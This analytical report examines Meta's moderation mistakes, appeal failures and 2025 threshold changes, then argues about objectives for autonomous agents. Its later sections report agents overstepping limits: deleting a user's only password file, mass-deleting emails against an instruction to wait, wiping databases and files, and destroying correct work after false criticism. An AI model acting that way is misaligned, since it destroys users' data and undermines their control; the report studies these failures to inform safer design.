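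Meta said in March 2026 that people would still make the final decision on appeals against bans. Users' reports are hard to reconcile with that, though some describe bans from before the statement. One woman told ABC7 News (*7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*) that Meta rejected her appeal against a child exploitation ban in less than a minute, which leaves little time for a person to look at an account. Meta did not answer Ströbele Romero's question in October 2026 about whether it guaranteed human review of an appeal. Perhaps people decide only the appeals that get past an automated stage.

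Ströbele Romero also found appeals that failed before any reviewer could see them. When Soza Martínez followed the link to contest his ban, he saw a notice that Meta was already reviewing his documents, although he had not sent any. The founder of PRAZZLE Arts, a Hamburg platform for artists, bought Meta's paid subscriptions to reach a human. She once spoke to someone, who couldn't help, and Meta made the ban permanent a few months later.

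### Accounts suspended during elections

Several mistakes in the autumn of 2026 affected political campaigns, for which a delay of hours can matter as much as a permanent ban. On 17 October, the No Kings coalition, which opposes President Trump, was holding nearly 3,000 events across the United States to encourage early voting when Meta suspended its Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m. The page came back after about 90 minutes, but the organisers did not regain full access until 5:33 p.m.

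Meta first blamed the suspension of the No Kings Instagram account on an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) reports the different explanation Meta gave the next day. Meta said a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI system, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags through the account at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that its security system flagged as bot-like. Meta did not say who was running the tool or why. It called the suspension an error and apologised.

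The security system seems to have correctly detected that the reading was automated, but taking a whole protest movement offline in response was a mistake. Slowing the tool down or asking the organisers to confirm their identity would probably have been enough. Rules of this kind will also produce more false positives as ordinary users start using AI tools to read for them, because fast automated reading will then be weaker evidence of an attack.

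The correction came about an hour after the suspension, and Meta said that an automated review had made it. Automated review can therefore work, at least when it considers something that the first system did not. But the coalition still lost its main channel at the busiest time of the day, which the correction could not undo.

Ten days later Meta suspended an Instagram page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. The suspension came a week before the election, while her campaign was posting from a rally. The notice cited the rules on "account integrity" and gave her until 25 April 2027 to appeal, almost six months after the vote. The page was back by the next morning (Carbonaro, 2026, *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*).

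In Brazil, Meta briefly stopped the campaign page of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva from running political ads in late September. Martins (2026) reports in *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* that Meta said some of the page's activities broke its rules but did not say which activities or which rules. The campaign appealed, and Meta lifted the restriction. In October the campaign complained to the electoral court about wider restrictions, and the court ordered Meta to treat Lula and his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, equally or pay about $98,000 a day.

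Meta denied any unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta's staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which they thought undermined Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula won on 25 October, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta, according to Wallace.

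A Brazilian non-profit, CTRL+Z, collected more than 1,100 reports of bans, restrictions and sudden losses of audience, over 90% of them from Lula's supporters. Dias (2026), the group's director, writes in *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil's Runoff Presidential Election* that the reports include activists' posts that Meta classed as child abuse or terrorism. As with Human Rights Watch's collection on Gaza, the people who answered a public call may not be typical, so the 90% figure doesn't establish that Meta favoured one side. Campaigns also post and attract attention in sudden bursts, which may be enough to set off security software.

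Meta gave the Brazilian court a list of 17 measures, according to Wallace. One was that a person would check within two hours whenever software restricted a presidential campaign's ad account. Meta can evidently arrange quick human review under court scrutiny, though doing the same for everyone would be much more expensive. Other users can wait months. ABC7 Chicago's *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* describes a photographer who had been appealing without success since October 2025. He said that he was losing business and contact with his cancer support community because of the ban.

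### Why reversal rates mislead

The reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, depends on who appeals and how well the platform reviews appeals, as well as on how many bans were wrong. Platforms sometimes cite a low rate as a sign that they make few mistakes. The table shows three invented platforms that each ban 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Independent reviewers overturn 90% of the wrong bans they see and 5% of the correct ones. Software that mostly repeats the first decision overturns 5% of the wrong bans and 1% of the correct ones.

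| How appeals work | Appeals against wrong bans | Appeals against correct bans | Bans reversed | Reversal rate | Wrong bans left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to make, independent reviewers | 600 | 1,800 | 630 | 26% | 460 |
| Easy to make, same software again | 600 | 1,800 | 48 | 2% | 970 |
| Hard to make, independent reviewers | 100 | 100 | 95 | 48% | 910 |

All three platforms wrongly ban the same number of people. The platform with the lowest reversal rate leaves the most wrongful bans in place. Making appeals harder raises the reversal rate from 26% to 48% without changing the bans. Multiplying the reversal rate by the total number of bans would give estimates ranging from 200 to 4,750 wrongful bans.

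Appeal records can also be wrong. In June 2025, Ryan's case would have counted as a ban that a human had confirmed, but Meta apologised for the ban a month later. A ban that Meta reverses because a journalist called may never appear in the appeals figures.

Skeadas and colleagues nevertheless want platforms to publish reversal rates, and a sudden rise in a platform's own rate could be an early warning of a fault. The Oversight Board asked for more detail on the bans themselves, including how many followed a single violation and under which rule. These figures would show where errors could do the most harm, but not how many errors there were.

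To estimate how many of its bans are wrong, Meta could draw a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed, and give them to reviewers who don't know what the software or earlier reviewers decided. The reviewers would need to hear from each account's owner, because they can't tell from the posts alone whether the account was hacked. If 2% of a sample of 2,000 bans were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 1.4% and 2.6%. To find cases like that of the threatened journalist, Meta would need a second sample, drawn from accounts that users had reported but Meta had left up.

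## Meta's move to higher removal thresholds

Meta checks samples of what it removes. In December 2024 it was removing millions of posts and comments a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes (*Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, 2025). The estimate left out removals made to stop large spam attacks. That same month Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, admitted that its error rates were "too high" (Nightingale, *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*). In January 2025 Meta set out to reduce them, in what is probably the largest test so far of giving wrong removals more weight.

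### What Meta changed

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the new approach in a video on 7 January. Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, said that governments and established media had "pushed to censor more and more". Over the following months, Meta made several changes:

- It audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes until engineers could improve them.
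- It raised the thresholds at which other systems removed posts.
- It required more than one layer of review before some removals.
- It gave some classifiers extra signals to work with.
- For less serious violations, it relied more on users to report a post before it acted.
- It narrowed its rules, dropping restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender identity.

Extra signals and reviews can make decisions more accurate. Higher thresholds and fewer searches mostly reduce removals, both right and wrong. Narrower rules change which posts count as violations. Because Meta made all these changes at about the same time, its results are hard to attribute to any one of them.

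Meta kept searching for illegal content and the most serious violations. It also kept hiding bullying from teenagers without waiting for a report, which makes sense if the same insult harms a 14-year-old more than an adult. For most other content, Meta was raising its removal thresholds, whereas in October 2023 it had lowered thresholds because of the war in Gaza.

The digital rights group EFF welcomed Meta's promise of fewer automated mistakes but criticised the company for loosening its rules selectively, particularly by allowing more hostile speech about LGBTQ people. A platform can correct over-enforcement of a rule without changing the rule, so one can support higher thresholds without supporting the new hate speech policy.

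### Results to mid-2026

Meta's main measure of what it misses is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to content that breaks its rules. The table lists Meta's reported changes in prevalence beside its figures on mistakes. It draws on the first-quarter report, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

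| Period | Mistakes | Main changes in prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | US mistakes down by about half | Facebook: bullying from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% | More people sharing such content and, for graphic content, also the effort to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | US mistakes down more than 75% | Violent and graphic content up on Facebook, nudity apparently up on Instagram | The effort to reduce mistakes (graphic content), better measurement (nudity) |
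| July–September 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | Nudity and graphic content up on both, bullying up on Facebook | Largely changes in how reviewers labelled samples |
| October–December 2025 | Wrong removals briefly more than doubled because of a bug | Graphic content on Facebook from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, nudity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Adjusted detection (graphic content), labelling changes (nudity) |
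| January–June 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the period | Nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, graphic content up by 0.05 points on both | Language models (nudity), real-world events (graphic content) |

The first two figures for mistakes cover only the United States, while the precision figures are worldwide. Worldwide precision improved much less than the American results might suggest. If 10–20% of removals were wrong in December 2024, the share the next autumn, roughly 10% on Facebook and 13% on Instagram, could be a large improvement or almost none. It then fell from about 13% to 8% on Instagram, but only from about 10% to 9% on Facebook.

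The number of wrong removals also remained large. Nightingale reports that Meta counted over 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day. Because people had posted hundreds of billions of items, Meta could truthfully say that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them.

A quarterly average can hide a serious fault. If wrong removals doubled for one week, the quarterly total would rise by only about 8%, but people posting that week would be twice as likely as usual to have a post wrongly removed.

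### How Meta counts its mistakes

Meta's precision figures are estimates from samples of removed items. If 900 items in a sample of 1,000 broke the rules, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. With samples of that size, Facebook's rise from 90% to 91% could be due to chance, although Meta may use much larger samples. The people who check the samples also make mistakes, so Meta sometimes has two people judge an item and a third settle any disagreement. The figures cover most but not yet all of Meta's removals.

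A percentage doesn't say how many people lost a post, so Meta also estimates a false positive volume, the number of legitimate items it removed. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company calculates this separately for each type of violation and adds up the results. Suppose it removes 300 million items as spam with 95% precision and 8 million for violence with 70% precision:

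(300 million × 5%) + (8 million × 30%) = 15 million + 2.4 million = 17.4 million.

Overall precision is then about 94%, even though nearly a third of the removals for violence are wrong. Spam makes up so much of the total that the overall figure is of little use to someone whose political post Meta mistook for a threat.

Mistakes can fall without any decision becoming more accurate. If Meta removed only half as much spam in this example, wrong removals would fall by 43%, to 9.9 million. Overall precision would drop slightly, because Meta's software is most precise on spam.

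Facebook's spam removals fell by about half when Meta began its new approach, from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Enforcement mistakes in the United States halved over the same period, but Engadget noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated that reduction. If the calculation included ordinary spam, much of the improvement could have come from spam, where removals also fall when spammers are less active.

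Independent checks of these numbers would help. EY examined Meta's enforcement figures for the end of 2021, but Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) does not list precision among the measures covered. Meta also publishes its enforcement report voluntarily, according to the independent dataset *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, so it can change what it measures.

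### Better judgement or fewer removals?

The number of mistakes is the number of removals multiplied by the share that are wrong. Suppose Meta removes 1,000 posts and 15% of the removals are wrong, for a total of 150 mistakes. If it cuts the wrong share to 9% and still removes 1,000 posts, it makes 90 mistakes, or 40% fewer. If it also halves its removals, it makes 45 mistakes, 70% fewer than the original 150.

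The lower error share accounts for 30 to 60 of the 105 avoided mistakes, depending on which change you count first, and the drop in removals accounts for the rest.

Meta's figures allow a rough version of this calculation. About 11% of its removals worldwide were wrong in the third quarter of 2025, counting Facebook and Instagram together. If the share of American removals that were wrong had fallen from 15% to 11%, that alone would have reduced mistakes by about 27%. To reach the reported 75% reduction, Meta would also have had to cut its American removals by about two-thirds. If the share had started at 20%, removals would still have had to fall by more than half.

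On these assumptions, the American improvement is explained more by Meta removing less content than by a smaller share of its removals being wrong. The assumptions could be wrong, since Meta may have improved its precision more in the United States than elsewhere. But the size of the implied cut is believable, because Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after.

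Raising the threshold usually lowers the share of removals that are wrong, even with the same classifier, because the platform stops removing the posts it was least sure about. A lower error share therefore doesn't prove that the platform has become better at telling violating posts from permitted ones.

Whether the change was worthwhile also depends on how many correct removals Meta gave up. In the example with 1,000 removals, 850 were correct at first. After the change, 455 of the 500 removals are correct. Meta has avoided 105 wrong removals but left up 395 bad posts that it used to remove, or about 3.8 bad posts for each mistake avoided. If the rules and the mix of posts stay the same, the change is worthwhile only if a wrong removal is at least 3.8 times as bad as leaving up a bad post.

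Switching off an unreliable classifier can prevent many more wrong removals for each bad post it leaves up. Suppose one classifier makes 800 removals with 95% precision and another makes 200 with 45% precision. Together they make 150 mistakes. Switching off the second prevents 110 of them and leaves up 90 more bad posts, which is worthwhile even if missing a bad post is slightly worse than wrongly removing a good one. Meta says it switched off systems of this kind. It also raised thresholds and stopped looking for many milder violations, and its headline figures don't show which of these changes prevented most of the mistakes.

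### Did more harmful content stay up?

Meta's main defence is that prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation. This is evidence that fewer removals did not cause a large increase in abuse on its platforms, but critics have good reasons to doubt that prevalence would have shown a moderate one.

SMEX (2025), a Lebanese digital rights group, objects that Meta now measures prevalence against looser rules. If the new rules permitted a fifth of what used to count as hateful conduct, views of the rest could rise by 25% without changing reported prevalence. SMEX also argues that mistakes fell partly because Meta removed less content, which fits the arithmetic above.

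Changes in labelling can raise or lower measured prevalence. Meta attributed several increases in 2025 largely to better training for the reviewers who label its samples. If that is right, its figures from before and after the training are not comparable. In March 2026 Meta said that its next reports would also use AI tools to measure prevalence. The later decline in nudity on Facebook, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement, may therefore partly reflect the change in measurement. If the decline is real, it is encouraging, because Facebook's precision did not fall over the same period.

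Violent and graphic content is the clearest exception to Meta's claim of stability. Its prevalence on Facebook roughly tripled, from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. New labelling and world events probably explain part of the increase. But for the second quarter of 2025, Meta attributed the increase on Facebook to its changes to reduce mistakes, and said it had taken steps to limit the rise. Because Meta had reason to prefer another explanation, this is the best evidence that it gave up some correct removals to avoid wrong ones.

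Social Media Today reported that Meta's automated detection fell in early 2025, by 12% for bullying and harassment and by 7% for hateful conduct. That could mean Meta was missing more abuse, or that it had switched off detectors that often made mistakes. A bug also reduced Facebook's removals of organised hate, so some of the drop in removals was accidental.

UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) reports that users felt less safe, based on a survey of 7,000 active users by three campaign groups, including the LGBTQ organisation GLAAD. The respondents were mostly women and LGBTQ people, so the survey can't estimate the experience of users in general. But it does cover people the new hate speech rules were most likely to affect, whose experience a platform-wide average could hide. Users can also be harmed by posts that Meta's rules now allow,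 which prevalence leaves out because it measures only content that breaks the rules.

### Abuse of members of Congress

The most detailed outside study comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had opposed the changes from the start. In early 2025, the group warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement. Automatic removals instead fell by about half. According to Ynetnews, user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, so they did not make up for the drop.

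For its 2026 study, CCDH chose the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. It collected nearly 8 million comments on their posts from the six months before and after the change, and used language models to find those that probably broke Meta's rules. According to Wired's *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026), CCDH applied Meta's current rules to both periods. This avoids the problem SMEX found in Meta's own figures.

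The number of abusive comments roughly tripled, which made the headlines, but the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The counts below come from Ynetnews, except the total for abusive comments, which comes from Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). The last column adjusts for the growth in comments.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Increase in number | Change as a share of all comments |
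|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | Up 66% |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | Up 71% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | No change |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | Up 28% |

The number of abusive comments matters because a politician who receives four times as many death threats is worse off, however many friendly comments arrive with them. But the share of comments that are abusive is a better guide to the effect of moderation, because more comments would bring more abuse even if Meta enforced its rules as before.

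Meta had also started recommending more political posts, which may be why the number of comments grew so much. *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, written soon after the announcement, predicted that changes to what Meta's feeds promote would probably matter more than changes to moderation. Posts recommended to strangers may also attract a more hostile audience than posts shown to a politician's followers, which could explain part of the rise in the share of threats. One of the two periods also included a presidential election, while the other included the first months of a new administration.

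The study has two further weaknesses. CCDH's classification was about 79% accurate when people checked it, so many of the flagged comments may have been harmless, though this would explain the increase only if false alarms became more common in the second period. The study also could not count comments that had disappeared before CCDH collected its data. If CCDH collected both sets at the same time, the older comments had more time to disappear, which would exaggerate the rise.

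Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). That doesn't contradict CCDH's findings, because prevalence is an average over all the content people view on a platform. An extra 30,000 hateful comments would be far too few to change it noticeably, even if they made life much worse for 100 politicians.

Wired had sent Meta a list of the abusive comments cited in the study, and many of them disappeared from Facebook in the hours before publication. If Meta deleted them, it presumably agreed that they broke its current rules. Meta's enforcement would then have missed them, and its narrower rules would not explain why they had stayed up.

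Meta said it would keep searching for the most serious violations and relax its search for milder ones, so harassment should have grown faster than threats. But threats grew by two-thirds as a share of comments, while harassment's share did not grow. Angrier politics could explain this, as could weaker enforcement against threats, since Security Management lists violence and incitement among the areas where Meta cut back its automated search.

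Meta has shown that a huge platform can make far fewer wrong removals without a general surge in measured violations. Its figures can't show how many more violations it missed for each wrong removal it avoided, which another company would need to know before copying it. If Meta still has the samples it used to measure prevalence in late 2024, today's reviewers could relabel them under today's rules, along with a new sample. Comparing the two would remove the effects of changed rules and labelling. To separate the effect of higher thresholds from changes in politics and in the feed, Meta would have to restore the old thresholds for a randomly chosen set of posts, then compare wrong removals and missed violations in that set with those in the remaining posts.

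## Objectives for autonomous agents

Meta's classifiers could only score posts, and its engineers could raise a classifier's threshold or switch it off. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. To tidy a mailbox, it might search the mail, write a script and delete whatever the script finds, without a person deciding on each step.

Over-enforcement by classifiers may be a warning to people who write objectives for agents. The argument has four steps:

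1. An agent pursues the objective that people give it, as a score or an instruction.
2. An objective that counts only misses gives the agent no reason to spare legitimate things.
3. A classifier has one fixed action, and people set its threshold. An agent chooses its actions and how widely to apply them.
4. Leaving wrong removals out of the objective can therefore do more damage with an agent than with a classifier.

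### An agent that clears out phishing

Suppose a mailbox holds 10,000 messages, of which 40 are phishing (fraudulent messages that try to steal passwords or money). The owner tells an agent to remove the phishing and scores it only on how much phishing remains. The table compares four plans, using invented figures. The last column also counts lost legitimate messages, with a penalty of 0.01 for each one and 1 for each missed phishing message.

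| Plan | Phishing left | Legitimate messages lost | Cost counting only misses | Cost with the added price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Read each message and delete those that look like phishing | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Delete everything from senders outside the address book | 1 | 3,000 | 1 | 31 |
| Delete everything | 0 | 9,960 | 0 | 99.6 |

An email agent penalized only for the phishing it misses could get the best possible score by emptying the mailbox. A spam filter that gave wrong removals no weight would also flag every message, but it could only take the actions its designers had given it, such as moving messages to the spam folder. An agent with enough permissions could delete the messages permanently, then delete the backup because it also contains phishing. If the score also covered next week's phishing, the agent could improve it further by closing the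 account.

Even a tiny penalty for lost messages changes the result. The careful plan has the lowest total penalty of the four as long as the penalty for a lost message is between about 0.001 and 3.6 times the penalty for a missed phishing message, so the owner needs only a rough estimate of that ratio. If a lost message is much worse than that, as the designers of early spam filters believed, the agent should move suspicious messages to a folder and delete nothing.

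### Do agents take objectives literally?

Current agents don't maximise a stated objective as literally as in the example. People who ask an agent to tidy a folder rarely list the files it should keep, and the agent usually keeps them anyway. Its training on human writing and feedback has given it a fair idea of what such requests mean.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often coding agents do things the user has not authorised. They gave agents 500 harmless tasks that could be completed without overstepping but also offered a tempting unauthorised action. In one task, a user asks for a clean-up of a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of some passwords. The paper shows four agents attempting this task, three of which deleted the passwords.

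The table shows how often three AI models overstepped when they ran inside four agent programs. Qu and colleagues tested the programs without the extra permission checks that some of them offer.

| Agent program | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

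Across all the combinations tested, agents overstepped in 10.8% of runs. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because human checkers disagreed with about a quarter of the violations they reviewed. The tasks were also built to tempt the agent, so ordinary use should produce fewer violations. Agents that usually stay within unstated limits are not literal maximisers, but someone who uses one every day could still lose something important.

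Stating an agent's limits helps, though it is unclear how much. On 76 tasks, removing a paragraph that said what the agent was allowed to do raised GLM-4.6's rate in Claude Code from 0% to 17.1%. When Qu and colleagues also varied several other features of the tasks, the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

Norms learned in training can also cause damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that had finished a task correctly and were then falsely told that their work was wrong. Some recognised the evidence that the work was right and destroyed it anyway. They seem to have been too ready to agree with the user, and no objective that counted only misses caused the damage.

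The first premise is therefore too strong. An agent follows its objective together with many habits from training, and an omission from the objective matters most when those habits give little guidance or the wording of the task encourages the agent to act against them. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) gives the best evidence that wording can have this effect. It examined reworded requests that led agents operating a computer to do harm. In 100 of the rewordings, or 22.9%, the request stressed a "clean", "tidy" or "minimal" result, and agents treated source files and backups as clutter. The researchers were searching for harmful rewordings, so this percentage doesn't show how often requests to tidy up lead to harm.

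### Organisations that behaved like agents

The failures of automated moderation, benefits and payment systems are weak evidence about AI optimisers, because people made most of the decisions that caused them and no classifier learned to improve its score by removing everything. Officials in Michigan spread wages evenly over a quarter, HMRC's staff moved the payroll check, and Meta's managers lowered thresholds during a war.

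But an organisation, like an agent and unlike a classifier, chooses its own methods. Benefits agencies used that freedom to suspend payments before asking questions and to leave some refusals out of their reports. Their history supports the second premise, that people with broad discretion neglect what their targets don't cover.

The comparison with officials is imperfect. Officials have budgets and careers to protect, while an agent tidying a folder has no such stake in the outcome. But officials also work slowly, and complaints, journalists and courts can stop them, whereas an agent can finish before its user notices anything.

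The third premise also needs qualifying, since people still decide what an agent may do without asking. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks than the other programs, although this comparison leaves out OpenHands runs that timed out, so asking first did not obviously make it less useful. The designers of an agent program can thus choose when it must ask, which works rather like setting a threshold.

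### Mail, files and databases that agents destroyed

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, let an agent work on her real inbox. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that operates agents from the user's own computer. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for her approval, but it began archiving and deleting emails in bulk. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails. She could not stop it remotely, and wrote on X that she had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (Goldman, 2026).

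Yue's instruction to wait had protected her mail, but OpenClaw dropped the instruction when it compressed the agent's record of the session. Her inbox was so large that the record had outgrown the amount of text the model could handle. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that Yue had already deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to "be proactive". A better-worded objective would not have helped if the software had dropped that too, but a mail account that let the agent read and label messages without deleting them would have protected her mail.

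Other agents destroyed data because they misjudged what a command would affect. In September 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reportedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear inside another, so a command that follows junctions while emptying one folder can empty others too. Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the deletion also removed data that might have helped to undo it.

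In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on an Anthropic model, wiped the main database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes the case. Qu and colleagues note that the command didn't need human confirmation and that the company's backup was on the same storage volume as the database. The agent's mistake started the loss, but the lack of a confirmation step made it possible, and the location of the backup made it hard to repair.

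For some incidents the cause is still unclear. An agent asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The agent's apology cited its "own carelessness", but a model can produce a fluent apology without reliable information about what went wrong. Another agent, which had access to a production server, reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

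Few of these cases closely fit the argument about one-sided objectives. Nobody scored the agents on how much they deleted, and renumbering pages gives no reason to delete anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal incident log that includes a better example. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code) without saying what to keep. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

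Larger collections of incidents show what agents damage but not how often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 reports of agents harming files or of people exploiting agents to do so. Overwriting was the most common harm (44%), ahead of deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). In 42% of reports, the harm reached outside the project the agent was working on. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31.1% of the failures it studied and concluded that agents rarely fail safely. People report disasters more readily than near misses, so these percentages probably overstate how serious a typical failure is.

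### Research on side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists this problem, which it calls negative side effects, among the main difficulties in building safe AI. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its reward counts only the cleaning. A designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that a complex environment contains too many kinds of things like the vase for anyone to list.

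Researchers therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the world:

score = task reward − *β* × impact.

Here *β* is the weight the designer gives to impact, and impact is the difference between what the agent causes and some baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed measuring impact by how many situations the agent had made harder to reach. An agent that smashes a vase can never get back to a room with an unbroken vase, so this measure penalizes it even if the designer never mentioned vases. Alexander Turner and colleagues instead measured how much an action changed the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals.

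These penalties can create bad incentives of their own. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) rewarded an agent for remaining able to do tasks it might receive later. An agent with that reward may also stop people from making those tasks impossible. In the mailbox, it might prevent the owner from deleting old mail because a later task could require it. To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded the agent only for future tasks that would still have been possible if it had followed a default course, such as doing nothing.

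*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner et al., 2022) explains why a penalty on side effects can be rational. When an agent has only a rough version of its user's goal and will learn the true goal later, its best policy is to balance progress on the rough goal against its ability to do many different things once it knows more. For example, moving suspicious mail to a folder instead of deleting it leaves the agent able to carry out almost any later instruction about that mail.

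Designers still have to choose the baseline, the measure of impact and *β*, which *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) treats as hard problems. A penalty on all change also discourages useful change. Amodei and colleagues noted that a side effect everyone likes needs no penalty, because designers want to avoid harm to other people. Most early experiments used small simulated worlds, where a computer can work out which situations remain reachable, but nobody can do that for a company's servers.

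More recent evidence suggests that the main difficulty is now judging what the user has agreed to, rather than recognising harmful side effects. Anthropic built a classifier that checks Claude Code's proposed actions before they run, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent then overwrote the project's shared history. A general penalty on impact would have counted against that action whether or not the user had agreed to it, so distinguishing the two cases requires knowing what the user would accept.

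### A price or a cap

Penalizing an agent for wrong actions is the most direct remedy, and the mailbox example shows that even a rough penalty can rule out the worst plans. But a penalty covers only the harms it specifies. A penalty for deleting messages does not stop an agent from blocking future mail, or from doing something that leads another company's software to react, as when a tool using Claude caused Meta to suspend the No Kings account. Someone also has to detect wrong actions before they can count against the agent.

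The alternative is a hard cap on the false positive rate. The designer sets the highest acceptable rate and then catches as many bad items as possible without exceeding it, an approach statisticians call Neyman-Pearson classification. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which bad items are twice as common as legitimate ones. The threshold that minimises total errors wrongly flags 25.7% of legitimate items, compared with 5% under a 5% cap.

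The cap makes the system miss more bad items. The example's figures fit scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart. Given 100 legitimate and 200 bad items, the first threshold would wrongly flag about 26 legitimate items and miss 18 bad ones, while the capped threshold would wrongly flag 5 and miss 72. The cap adds about 2.6 misses for each wrong removal it prevents.

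Designers can also easily set a cap on the false positive rate that the system then exceeds. The obvious method is to choose the threshold that flags 5% of a sample of legitimate items. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets. The actual false positive rate was above 5% in about half of them, because a sample is as likely to be slightly easier to classify than the full population as slightly harder.

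The correction allows for the chance that a sample understates the false positive rate. The designer scores *n* legitimate items that the classifier was not trained on. If the threshold flags *m* of them, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds the cap *α* is at most the chance of getting *m* or fewer flags when each item has probability *α* of being flagged. The designer picks the lowest threshold that keeps this chance below a chosen limit, such as 5%. With 1,000 items, a 5% cap and a 5% limit, the threshold may flag at most 38 items instead of 50.

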